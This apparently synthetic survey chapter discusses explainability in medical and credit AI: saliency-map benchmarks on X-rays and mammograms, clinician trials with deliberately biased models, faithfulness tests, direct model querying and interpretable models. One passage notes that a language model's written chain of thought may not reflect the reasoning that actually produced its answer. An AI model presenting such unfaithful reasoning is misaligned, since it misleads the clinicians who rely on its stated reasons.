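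A diagnostic model, unlike a drug, can contradict the doctor. Without reasons for the model's output, a doctor who disagrees can only compare its track record with her own. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a clinician should understand a technology well enough to apply her own judgement to it. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* calls for systems that let physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate it.

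The strongest argument for explaining individual predictions is that a doctor who always defers to a model will sometimes give up a correct diagnosis, and she can't tell from validation when this happens. Suppose the question is whether a bone is broken, the doctor is right for 90% of patients and the model for 95%, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients, they would disagree on about 140. The model would be right on about 95 of these and the doctor on about 45. If she always defers, she will be wrong about those 45 patients.

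An explanation could help her if it looks different when the model is wrong. Suppose the map highlights the label on the film in 27 of the 45 cases where the model is wrong, but in only 19 of the 95 where it is right. If she overrules the model whenever the map highlights the label, and follows the model otherwise, she gets 103 of the 140 cases right, compared with 95 if she always follows the model. But if the map highlights the label in a fifth of both groups (9 cases and 19), the same policy gets only 85 right, 10 fewer than if she had followed the model without the map.

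So population testing and help with the individual case are less opposed than they seem, because we need a population test to learn whether a map helps doctors spot errors. The test would compare doctors with and without the map. It should also include a simple confidence score, which might help just as much. The next section covers such experiments.

A doctor must also answer for her decision, and a statistical warning is not enough to justify it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that clinicians who mistake an explanation for the real reasons for a tool's output may believe they understand the tool when they don't, and may overlook evidence about the patient. This would make it harder to show that they acted as a reasonable physician would. Giving a false reason is therefore worse for accountability than admitting that the model gives none.

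### What the patient is owed

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with the AI's. A doctor might then have to recommend an operation without being able to explain why. Mattioli and Pelillo add that patients are vulnerable and depend on their doctor's commitment to them, so their trust requires more than a good success rate.

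This doesn't mean the patient needs an attribution. Someone with a suspicious mammogram wants to know what the spot might be, how sure the doctor is and what would happen if they waited. The first answer comes from medical knowledge and further tests such as a biopsy, and validation helps with the second. A heat map contributes little to any of the three answers. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, go further and argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests at all.

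*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) takes a middle position. It proposes minimum standards that depend on the clinical situation and its risks, with enough explanation for doctors and patients to understand what the model's output means for care. Hatherley and colleagues would combine post-hoc explanations with "institutional" ones, which cover who built the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. A patient can follow an institutional explanation, and it contains claims she can check, unlike a heat map.

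### Is it a choice between validation and explanation?

Cinà and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because a hospital can both test a model thoroughly and explain it. They are right that the third premise alone is not a reason to reject explanations. The case for leaving them out depends on the second premise, that explanations mislead, and on the drawbacks that Babic and colleagues list.

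They also point to weaknesses in clinical trials, which are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can be out of date by the time they finish. Explanations could save effort by exposing clinically implausible models before a trial begins. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use by developers. But a wrong explanation may lead a developer to throw out a good model, or to keep a bad one because its explanation seems clinically plausible.

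Others would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares post-hoc explanation, reliance on proven accuracy and interpretability by design, and finds the last most promising. A later section covers Cynthia Rudin's case for such models. Babic and colleagues also want them where fairness matters, such as when a model's predictions decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would accept some loss of accuracy there because they think patients should know the rules in advance. They would use the more accurate black box to detect abnormal heart rhythms. Whether doctors have to choose between accuracy and interpretability depends on the task, and Mattioli and Pelillo cite work in which interpretable models matched the best black boxes.

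### What a perfectly faithful explanation would change

If a method always correctly identified which features a model used, some arguments against explanations would no longer hold, but others would.

| Claim | What it rests on | With a perfectly faithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations misreport what the model used | tests of particular methods | false |
| Explanations make users overconfident | experiments on people | could still be true |
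| A heat map leaves the reason to the viewer | the form of the explanation | still true of heat maps |
| Knowing the model's reason doesn't show that its output is right | logic | still true |
| Validation measures error rates directly | logic, and representative patients | still true |
| A requirement to explain would cost accuracy | comparisons of models, task by task | false, if the method worked on every model |

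The first claim depends most on the methods available in 2021, but it is not out of date. A review published in April 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still lists instability, inconsistency between methods, limited fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation as problems. Some of the limits are mathematical, so better software won't remove them.

Language models change the third claim. Many of them write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This closes the interpretability gap in one sense, since the text gives a reason and the doctor doesn't have to supply one. But the stated reason may not be the one that produced the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* warns that such text can appear to provide clinical reasoning while misleading the doctor, which is a more persuasive form of the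 ersatz understanding described in 2021.

The fourth claim would hold however much explanation methods improved. In a well-known case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who read this as a fact about the disease might have sent an asthmatic patient home. *To explain or not to explain* also warns that clinicians can mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

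But a doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would have seen that something was wrong, which she could not have learned from the overall error rate. A faithful explanation can therefore give her a reason to reject an output, even though it can't prove that an output is correct. That is a good reason to want faithful explanations, but it doesn't support a rule requiring the unreliable ones now available.

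## What tests on medical images and clinicians found

A heat map can help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis only if the map looks different when the model is wrong and the doctor notices the difference. Both conditions are hard to test, so researchers began by checking whether maps highlight the area that a radiologist would mark.

### Maps and radiologists' markings

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. In one collection, 246 of the 1,068 test images had outlines of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), and in the other, 601 of 1,486 had boxes around pneumonia. The researchers trained networks to detect each disease and treated each pixel's brightness in a saliency map as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the marked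 area. They scored the guesses by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked pixel is brighter than every unmarked one.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the markings on other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

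The map in the second row is the same for every patient and uses neither the patient's X-ray nor the network. Only XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions, beat it on both datasets. The networks in the last row were trained on the markings, which the saliency methods did not use. Their lead supports the paper's advice to train a network to locate the disease if that is what the hospital wants, but it is weak evidence about whether the maps explain the original networks.

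All eight methods failed at least one of the paper's four criteria, but some failures matter more than others. XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed the random-weights test, which casts doubt on whether its maps depend on what the network learned. Low similarity between maps from two trained networks is less worrying, because the networks may rely on different features. Guided Backpropagation passed the random-weights test here, but the bar may have been too low. A map only had to change by more than the typical difference between two patients' maps, and chest X-rays look much alike.

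A fair target for a saliency map is to locate a finding as well as a second radiologist would. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays, then asked a separate group of radiologists to mark the same findings. A map counted as a hit if its brightest pixel lay inside the first two radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM did best of seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the second group's, and 66% lower for lung lesions.

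Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular findings, probably in part because its resolution is low. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of its 14 by 14 grid covers about 140 by 140 pixels. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the area Grad-CAM highlighted overlapped the reference outlines better than the second group's markings did. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, so overlap with one set of outlines is a noisy standard.

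Saporta and colleagues compared the maps with the radiologists only on findings that the network had correctly detected, so their results don't cover maps produced when the network is wrong. They also found that the maps overlapped the outlines better when the network was more confident. They suggest that maps may be safer to use in those cases, though those are also the cases where a doctor least needs a second check.

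### Why marking the lesion doesn't prove that the model used it

The network in that study detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, but the brightest pixel of its Grad-CAM map lay on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised these patients by something else, which the map correctly showed, or it may have used the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues point out that either could produce a poor score, so a hospital that relied on the maps might reject a good model.

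A hit is just as ambiguous. Suppose a network identifies collapsed lungs by the drain that doctors insert to treat them. The tip of the drain often lies inside the collapsed area, and one cell of Grad-CAM's grid can cover both. The map then counts as a hit, although the network would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a lesion by removing it from the image and running the network again. Jaheen (2026) did this with mammograms in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and recording how far the malignancy score fell. Jaheen then did the same for up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted the average fall for those areas. If the score falls by 1.5 when the lesion is filled in and by an average of 0.3 when ordinary tissue is filled in, the network's reliance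 on the lesion is 1.2. The filled-in image may still be unusual input for the network, but the subtraction corrects for much of that effect.

Jaheen wanted to know whether maps are worse for women with dense breasts, whose white tissue can hide a cancer. The audit covered 1,345 mammograms with malignant lesions from 751 patients, three kinds of convolutional network and three explanation methods. It counted a hit if the map's peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones. A second score compares the lesion with the rest of the breast:

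$$\log_2 \frac{\text{saliency per pixel in the lesion}}{\text{saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast}}$$

A score of 1 means that the lesion is twice as bright as its surroundings, and a uniform map scores 0 regardless of the lesion's size. Negative numbers in the table mean worse maps in dense breasts.

| Difference between dense and non-dense breasts | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
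|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 cancers | -14.1 | -10.4 | -12.7 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, similar cases | -7.6 | -3.7 | -6.8 |
| Brightness score | -0.86 | -0.62 | -1.27 |
| Brightness score, similar cases | -0.15 | +0.10 | -0.56 |

The rows for similar cases adjust for differences such as lesion type and size. Type mattered most. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in the others, and maps marked them much less clearly than solid lumps. After adjustment, only the brightness gap for occlusion was statistically significant. That gap came mostly from one of the three networks, and it lost significance when the adjustment could differ between methods. Women with dense breasts receive worse maps whatever the cause, but the evidence that density itself makes the maps worse is weak. However, adjustment may also remove a real effect,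 because density influences which lesions doctors find.

The lesion-removal test suggests that the maps are only partly to blame. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, and this held, though only just, in similar cases (a difference of -0.24, 95% interval -0.46 to -0.02). If a network relies less on the lesion, a faithful map should mark the lesion less clearly. A radiologist would call that map worse, but it would explain the network better than one that highlighted the cancer every time.

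The audit used digitised film from a single collection, and every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had found. It included no cancers that dense tissue hides completely, where help would be most valuable.

### Maps as a warning of errors at a new hospital

A doctor who uses an X-ray model at a new hospital needs a sign that a particular prediction is wrong, because she doesn't have the right answers to compare a saliency map with. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps provide one. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to 12 findings per image, this gave 303,768 decisions for each model.

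The models often raised false alarms. Depending on the model and the hospital, between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were wrong, so there was plenty for a warning signal to catch. As a measure of how sensible a map looked, the researchers used

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and gets 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. The researchers compared $E$ with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off for reporting a finding. The first two columns of numbers below give the probability that a correct report scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the effect of adding $E$ to an error detector the researchers had built from confidence measures and calibrated on NIH cases.

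| Convolutional network at | Confidence | Chest focus $E$ | Change from adding $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | -0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | -0.023 |

For the transformer, $E$ was at or near chance everywhere, and adding it never improved the detector by more than 0.005. LIME and SHAP maps, computed for a subset of images, were no better for the transformer. Confidence was a modest but useful guide. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's reports were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ reduced it to 50%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest $E$ slightly raised the error rate.

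Adding $E$ made the detector worse in Hanoi because it had learned at the NIH that a map concentrated on the chest was a slightly bad sign, whereas in Hanoi it was a good one. Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal between hospitals, though the relation at the NIH was very weak. For single findings, such as pneumonia alone, $E$ was usually close to chance at both hospitals. Much of the change probably came from a different mix of findings, as the researchers say. A hospital would still face the problem, since it can't know the mix of errors in advance.

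The way the convolutional network computes its score helps to explain why the map adds so little. The network ends by averaging a grid of evidence and adding a constant. If $M$ is the class activation map, which is Grad-CAM's map before it drops negative values and rescales, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, $z$ is the score and $b$ the constant. For example, a 2 by 2 grid with the values 6, 2, 0 and 0 and a constant of -1 gives a score of 1. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it is the same evidence that produced the score. A confident false alarm has strong evidence behind it, usually somewhere in the chest, so its map looks much like that of a correct diagnosis.

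The measure is crude. It gives a map that highlights the wrong lung the same score as one that highlights the pneumonia. A radiologist might notice that immediately, but none took part in this test of errors. When the researchers recalibrated the detector on labelled local cases from Stanford, adding $E$ somewhat improved the detection of missed findings, by 0.03 for the convolutional network and 0.05 for the transformer, but it still didn't help with false alarms.

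### Four outcomes that studies of clinicians can measure

Doctors' benefit from a heat map can be measured by their trust in the model, their accuracy or how many of the model's errors they catch, but none of these shows whether the map is faithful. Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers for each of 100 patients and is right about 90. A doctor who sees only its answers accepts 80 of the 90 correct ones and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so she is right about 85 patients. If a heat map then convinces her to accept every answer, she trusts the model more and is right about 90 patients, but she no longer catches any of the model's errors.

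| Outcome | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | how the model's output changes when the highlighted area changes |
| Trust | how clinicians rate the model or map, or how readily they follow its advice |
| Diagnostic accuracy | how often clinicians are right with and without the map |
| Detection of wrong advice | how often clinicians reject the model's wrong answers |

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists judged heat maps for a model that detects a group of muscle diseases. The model classified about 95% of images correctly in cross-validation. Each radiologist marked the diseased muscle on five MRI scans, rated the model's maps for those scans, and said how far they trusted the model. Five distrusted it and two tended to distrust it. None agreed that the maps avoided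 irrelevant areas, though a few called individual maps "fairly useful".

This criticism of the maps may have been justified. Blurring the most highlighted areas first lowered the model's confidence, on average, hardly any faster than blurring the least highlighted areas first. But the radiologists couldn't see that result. They judged the maps by anatomy, and they disagreed about which muscle was diseased. In one map, 80% of the saliency lay on diseased muscle as outlined by a senior radiologist, but the figure ranged from 0% to 84% when measured against the seven radiologists' own markings.

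The study by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the model without the maps, so it can't show that the maps caused the distrust. It also didn't test whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis, and it used a very small sample of seven people rating five maps.

Other clinicians have rated heat maps highly, but high ratings are not evidence of faithfulness. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey of 97 clinicians who gave Grad-CAM high marks for clarity and trust. Arun and colleagues mention eye specialists who rated Guided Backpropagation highly, even though its maps often just trace edges.

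The clearest positive result in the review, from a randomised comparison with 118 people, also concerns ratings. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This suggests that the kind of explanation matters, and that results for heat maps may not apply to other kinds. But the participants weren't medical experts, and better ratings don't show that anyone made better decisions.

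Another study in the review had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map is too small to distinguish from chance. If every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875.

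This design is better than a satisfaction survey because it separates the effect of the map from that of the prediction. Its weakness is the fixed order, because by the time the surgeons saw the map, they had spent more time with the case and might have improved without it. Even the small gain is therefore hard to attribute to the map. However, a study of this size could miss a benefit of a point or two. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

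**Detection of wrong advice.** An average across all cases can hide what happens when the model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving some clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 were randomly assigned to see predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

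According to HealthDay (2023), each clinician read nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the cases had no AI input, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own.

When clinicians saw a normal model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. Because they saw both together, this gain doesn't show that the explanations helped. When they saw a biased model's predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below the baseline. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the trial, explanations did not reduce this harm.

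The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations openly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still didn't recover from the bad advice. This casts serious doubt on the hope that more faithful maps will be enough. A map can correctly show that the model used the bones, but the doctor still has to realise that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, and then overrule the model.

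The result fits Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, in which people with SmoothGrad maps failed to reject a faulty model even after a warning. The clinician study is stronger evidence for medicine because it randomised several hundred professionals and scored their diagnoses. But the participants worked through written cases in a survey, without a patient present or a colleague to ask. Radiologists also read more X-rays than most hospital doctors, so they might have noticed the problems with the maps sooner. The study tested only one style of explanation, and a written one, such as "this prediction is based mainly on bone density", could have worked better.

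### What this means for the false-hope argument

Ghassemi and colleagues' second premise was that current explanations fail in ways that can mislead a doctor about an individual patient. The evidence best supports the first part of that premise, that explanations fail. Maps didn't help separate false alarms from correct reports in the hospital study, and explanations didn't protect clinicians from biased advice in the randomised trial. The two results support each other because the hospital study tested whether the map contains a usable warning, while the trial tested whether a clinician acts on a warning that is there.

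The claim that explanations mislead has less support. In the trial, the biased predictions caused the harm, and the results don't show that explanations made it worse. The neurosurgeons were no less accurate when they saw a map. Heat maps look more like a weak safeguard than a cause of wrong diagnoses, though a hospital can still come to harm if it relies on them in place of a better safeguard.

Studies have found mixed results on whether explanations win clinicians' trust. Seven radiologists distrusted a model with heat maps, while 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly. Trust alone is also the wrong target, because clinicians should trust a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and a single rating can't show whether they do.

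The hospital study gives some support to the third premise, that validation is a more direct route to safe and fair models. With the cut-off from the NIH, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (oedema) fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford. The network still ranked patients with oedema well above most others, so a hospital with labelled local cases could have found the fault by counting errors and largely fixed it by choosing a new cut-off. But none of these studies tested whether a team given validation data finds more faults than a team given explanations, so the premise is still supported mainly by argument.

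## What to do when explanations conflict

Someone with two conflicting explanations can often run the model again, and a well-chosen run may answer her question better than either explanation does. She first has to know what to change, so the procedure starts with her question:

1. State the end-task, including the output, the feature and the size of change that matter.
2. Check that both explanations concern the same output, features and baseline.
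3. Discard an explanation that fails a test relevant to the end-task.
4. Change the input and run the model again.
5. Report the answer with the assumptions behind it.

### State the end-task

"Which feature mattered most?" has several correct answers, as the five methods showed for $x_1^2x_2$. Bilodeau and colleagues make their questions about recourse and spurious features precise by specifying which feature may change, within what range, and what change in output counts. The loan applicant rated 2 for income and 6 for history might ask, "If my income rating rose to 5 and nothing else changed, would I get the loan?"

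A vague question can mislead experts too. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise how researchers interpreted Shapley values when studying the eligibility rules of cancer trials. The researchers took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares death rates between two groups. But a rule's positive and negative effects can cancel out in its Shapley value, leaving it near zero. Someone who wants to know whether to drop one rule from the current set can remove it and recalculate the ratio.

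The user should write her question down before she looks at the explanations, or she may choose a question that suits the explanation she prefers. Some questions aren't about the model. A doctor who wants to know whether her patient has pneumonia needs the model's error rate and evidence about the patient, and a better explanation of the model can't replace either.

### Check that the explanations are comparable

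Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol. The user compares the outputs and features, then the value functions and baselines, and then estimates each method's numerical error by running it with more samples or steps. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. The protocol takes little work and may resolve the conflict within minutes. Checking how the software draws the results also helps, because it may drop signs, clip large values or smooth a map, so two pictures can differ when the underlying numbers don't.

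Methods with matched settings can also agree on an answer that is easy to misread. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agreed perfectly about the model $0.75x^2 - x$, but the obvious reading of their shared answer was wrong. The baseline therefore has to suit the end-task as well as match the other explanation's baseline. The gradient has no baseline, so on most models no choice of settings will make it comparable with SHAP.

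### Discard explanations that fail a relevant test

A test is relevant if failing it makes the explanation unreliable for the question at hand. For example, a saliency map that ignores a network's last layer can't reliably show a user why the network chose one class over another.

| End-task | Reason to discard an explanation | What to ask the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which rating should the applicant improve? | following it doesn't raise her score | her score after each possible improvement |
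| Does the model use the watermark? | the method misses a watermark planted in a control model | the score with the watermark edited out |
| Why "malignant" and not "benign"? | the map is the same for both classes | both scores with the lesion filled in |
| Why is her score below the average? | the attributions don't add up to the difference | her score with one rating at a time set to a typical value |
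| Is this diagnosis right? | the map looked the same in past cases where the model was wrong | nothing, because the answer depends on the patient |

Testing conflicting explanations often rules out neither, because passing a test shows only that an explanation avoided one kind of failure. A test can also reject a correct explanation, as the randomisation test may do when a picture contains only one object. The user then has reason to query the model, but not yet to trust the explanation that scored higher.

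### Ask the model directly

Direct querying means changing a feature, running the model and recording the new output. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't apply to it, because the user measures the outputs she wants to know instead of inferring them from a comparison with a distant baseline.

For $f = x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 2), where the output is 2, a few queries give these changes:

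| Change made to one feature | Effect for $x_1$ | Effect for $x_2$ | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it by 0.1 | +0.42 | +0.10 | $x_1$ |
| Raise it by 10% | +0.42 | +0.20 | $x_1$ |
| Raise it as far as the user can, say 0.1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ | +0.42 | +1.00 | $x_2$ |
| Set it to zero | -2 | -2 | tie |

All four rankings are correct, and the end-task determines which one to use. A person who wants a higher output and can change $x_2$ much more easily than $x_1$ should look at the third row, even though the gradient ranks $x_1$ first.

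**How many queries it takes.** The applicant who asks about one particular rise needs one extra run. A guarantee that a feature has no noticeable effect anywhere in a range takes more. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. The user tries $n$ random increases of up to $\delta$ and concludes that the model responds to the feature if the output moves in any of them. This test never accuses a feature that has no effect. If the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, they give the probability of detecting it as

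$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The output can't jump, so if it has moved by $\varepsilon$ at one point, it must also differ from its starting value everywhere within $\varepsilon/L$ of that point. Any query in this interval of width $2\varepsilon/L$ detects the change. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each query has a 40% chance of landing in the interval, and five queries have a 92% chance of detecting the change.

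The formula is too optimistic if the output starts to move only near the end of the range, because half of the target then lies outside the range. Each query then hits the target with probability 0.2, so five queries find the effect only 67% of the time. For a single feature, evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. With the same numbers, increases of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 will reveal any movement of more than 0.01, because one of the three is always close enough.

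The number of queries needed grows quickly when features may matter only in combination, like ten pixels of a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues report over 90% sensitivity in this case with roughly 20,000 queries. Their formula gives about 22,000 for 90%, but a user choosing queries at random would need more than 22 million if the largest effect occurs when all ten pixels change by the full amount. A regular grid with three values per pixel takes $3^{10}$, or 59,049, queries and misses nothing. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, however the user chooses the queries.

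These query counts also depend on $L$, the most the output can change per unit of input, which users of deep networks rarely know. If $L$ were 100 instead of 1, the guarantee for one feature would take 250 evenly spaced queries instead of three.

Changing one feature at a time misses interactions between features. In the worked example, raising both features by 0.1 adds 0.54, slightly more than the sum of the separate effects. Setting both to zero removes 2, although the separate effects sum to 4. The problem is worse if a lender uses the larger of two equal ratings, because lowering either one alone has no effect. Twenty features have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so the user has to choose which to test.

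If the lender raises an applicant's payslip income but leaves her tax return unchanged, the resulting input probably doesn't match any real applicant. That is acceptable in an audit of the program, but for recourse the lender has to change linked features together.

The applicant usually can't run the lender's model herself, so she depends on the lender to do it and report the result honestly.

### Report the assumptions

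A number such as "income: 2" is hard to check if nobody knows the baseline. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that an author should report with any attribution:

- On the question: the model and the output; the features and how the software displays their scores; the baseline.
- On the method: the value function or the way of altering inputs; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical properties that hold; the number of samples or steps, with random seeds.
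- On the evidence: the result of a randomisation test; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could apply.

In a completed entry for TreeSHAP on a credit model with 14 features, the output is the predicted probability of default and the baseline is 1,000 reference samples. The entry also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It fits in one paragraph, and another analyst could use most of it to repeat the calculation.

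The proposed checklist has gaps. None of its ten items covers the end-task, so an author could complete the list and still answer the wrong question. The second example, for an image classifier, includes an insertion score of 0.74 but not the score of a random ranking, so readers can't judge whether 0.74 is good. The credit example includes a test with random weights, but tree models have no layers of weights, so it's unclear what the analyst would randomise. A completed checklist can therefore make a weak explanation look rigorous. An author can fix the largest gap by adding the end-task at the top and the results of any direct queries at the bottom.

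The applicant needs a much shorter explanation. If the pass mark is 5, the lender can tell her that income is the lower of her two ratings and that raising it to 5 would get her the loan.

### Averaging several methods

Averaging conflicting explanations produces attributions that are hard to interpret. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the average of the five methods' attributions is about (2.5, 1.3). These numbers aren't the slopes, the effects of removing the features or their shares of the output, so no experiment on the model could confirm them. The average also hides that some methods rank $x_1$ first while others report a tie, a disagreement that would have alerted the user that the methods measure different things. The average isn't neutral either, because it depends on which methods are included. Including several close relatives of the gradient pulls it towards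 the gradient without adding much evidence.

Averaging works better when the numbers measure the same quantity. Averaging repeated runs of LIME reduces sampling noise, and averaging over retrained models shows which features such models tend to use. Averages over baselines also have a clear meaning. For example, Integrated Gradients gives (4/3, 2/3) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 2) with the baseline (1, 0). The average, (2/3, 4/3), is the attribution relative to an equal mix of the two baselines.

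If the methods answer different questions, it's better to show their answers side by side. Sarpong and Commey describe the preferred practice in biomedical work as doing this and analyzing why the methods disagree.

### Finding regions where methods agree

GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, keeps the explanations separate and looks for groups of inputs on which they agree. It computes two kinds of explanation for a sample of the data and tries many ways to split the sample in two using one feature. It keeps the split that most reduces the total disagreement, then splits each group again, up to a depth that the user sets. Finally, it undoes splits that reduced the disagreement too little. It explains each group using only inputs from that group as the baseline.

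Herbinger and colleagues tested the splitting method on hourly rentals from the Capital Bikeshare system, with ten features for time and weather. One of the main splits separated working days from other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single curve for the effect of the hour describes neither well. After three rounds of splitting, which produce at most eight regions, the disagreement between a feature's effect alone and its effect alongside all the others fell to 3% or 4% of its original size for three types of model. The disagreement between marginal and conditional explanations fell to between 11% and 16%.

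These are large reductions, but splitting the data into regions also changes what the attributions measure. Among working days, the feature "working day" has the same value for every input, so its attribution is zero even though the model relies on it. The explanation therefore has to include the splits. If GRANITE split loan applicants by sex, for example, an auditor who looked only inside the regions would see no effect of sex.

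GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. An interaction like $x_1^2x_2$ changes smoothly, so splitting the inputs into a few regions can't remove it completely. Even when explanations agree, the usual reading of an attribution can be wrong. For example, $0.75x^2 - x$ has only one feature, so the feature's effect is the same whether it is measured alone or alongside all others. GRANITE has nothing to split, yet SHAP's attribution is still misleading. GRANITE is therefore more useful for learning how a model treats different groups than for advising one applicant.

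### Use a model that people can read

A lender can avoid much of this problem by choosing a model that people can understand directly. For example, people don't need SHAP to understand a rule that takes the smaller of two ratings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using such models wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone. Like Babic and colleagues, she objects that a separate explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it matches for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and defendants or patients can't easily tell which group they are in.

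Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. A list of three short rules using age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as well. She expects to find similar cases elsewhere, because a large Rashomon set often contains at least one simple model. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative.

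The objection about mismatch applies mainly to methods like LIME. How much accuracy a simpler model loses depends on the data. In Han and colleagues' experiment on home-equity loans, logistic regression did almost as well as the neural networks, so a lender with similar data would lose little accuracy by using it. Images and language are harder, since a short list of rules isn't enough to interpret a mammogram. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but these are much less transparent than a model with three rules.

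A large Rashomon set makes it plausible that a good simple model exists but doesn't guarantee it, and Rudin accepts that finding one can take considerable work. The lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by training a simple model and a black box and comparing them on the same held-out applications. If the black box is right one percentage point more often, it gets 100 more decisions right out of 10,000, and the lender can weigh that against being able to check the reason for every decision the simple model makes.

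Using a readable model doesn't remove every conflict. A user who knows that the model's formula is $x_1^2x_2$ can answer any precise question about it by hand, but the formula doesn't determine which feature is more important. Retraining a readable model can also change which of two correlated features it uses.

### An interpretable language model

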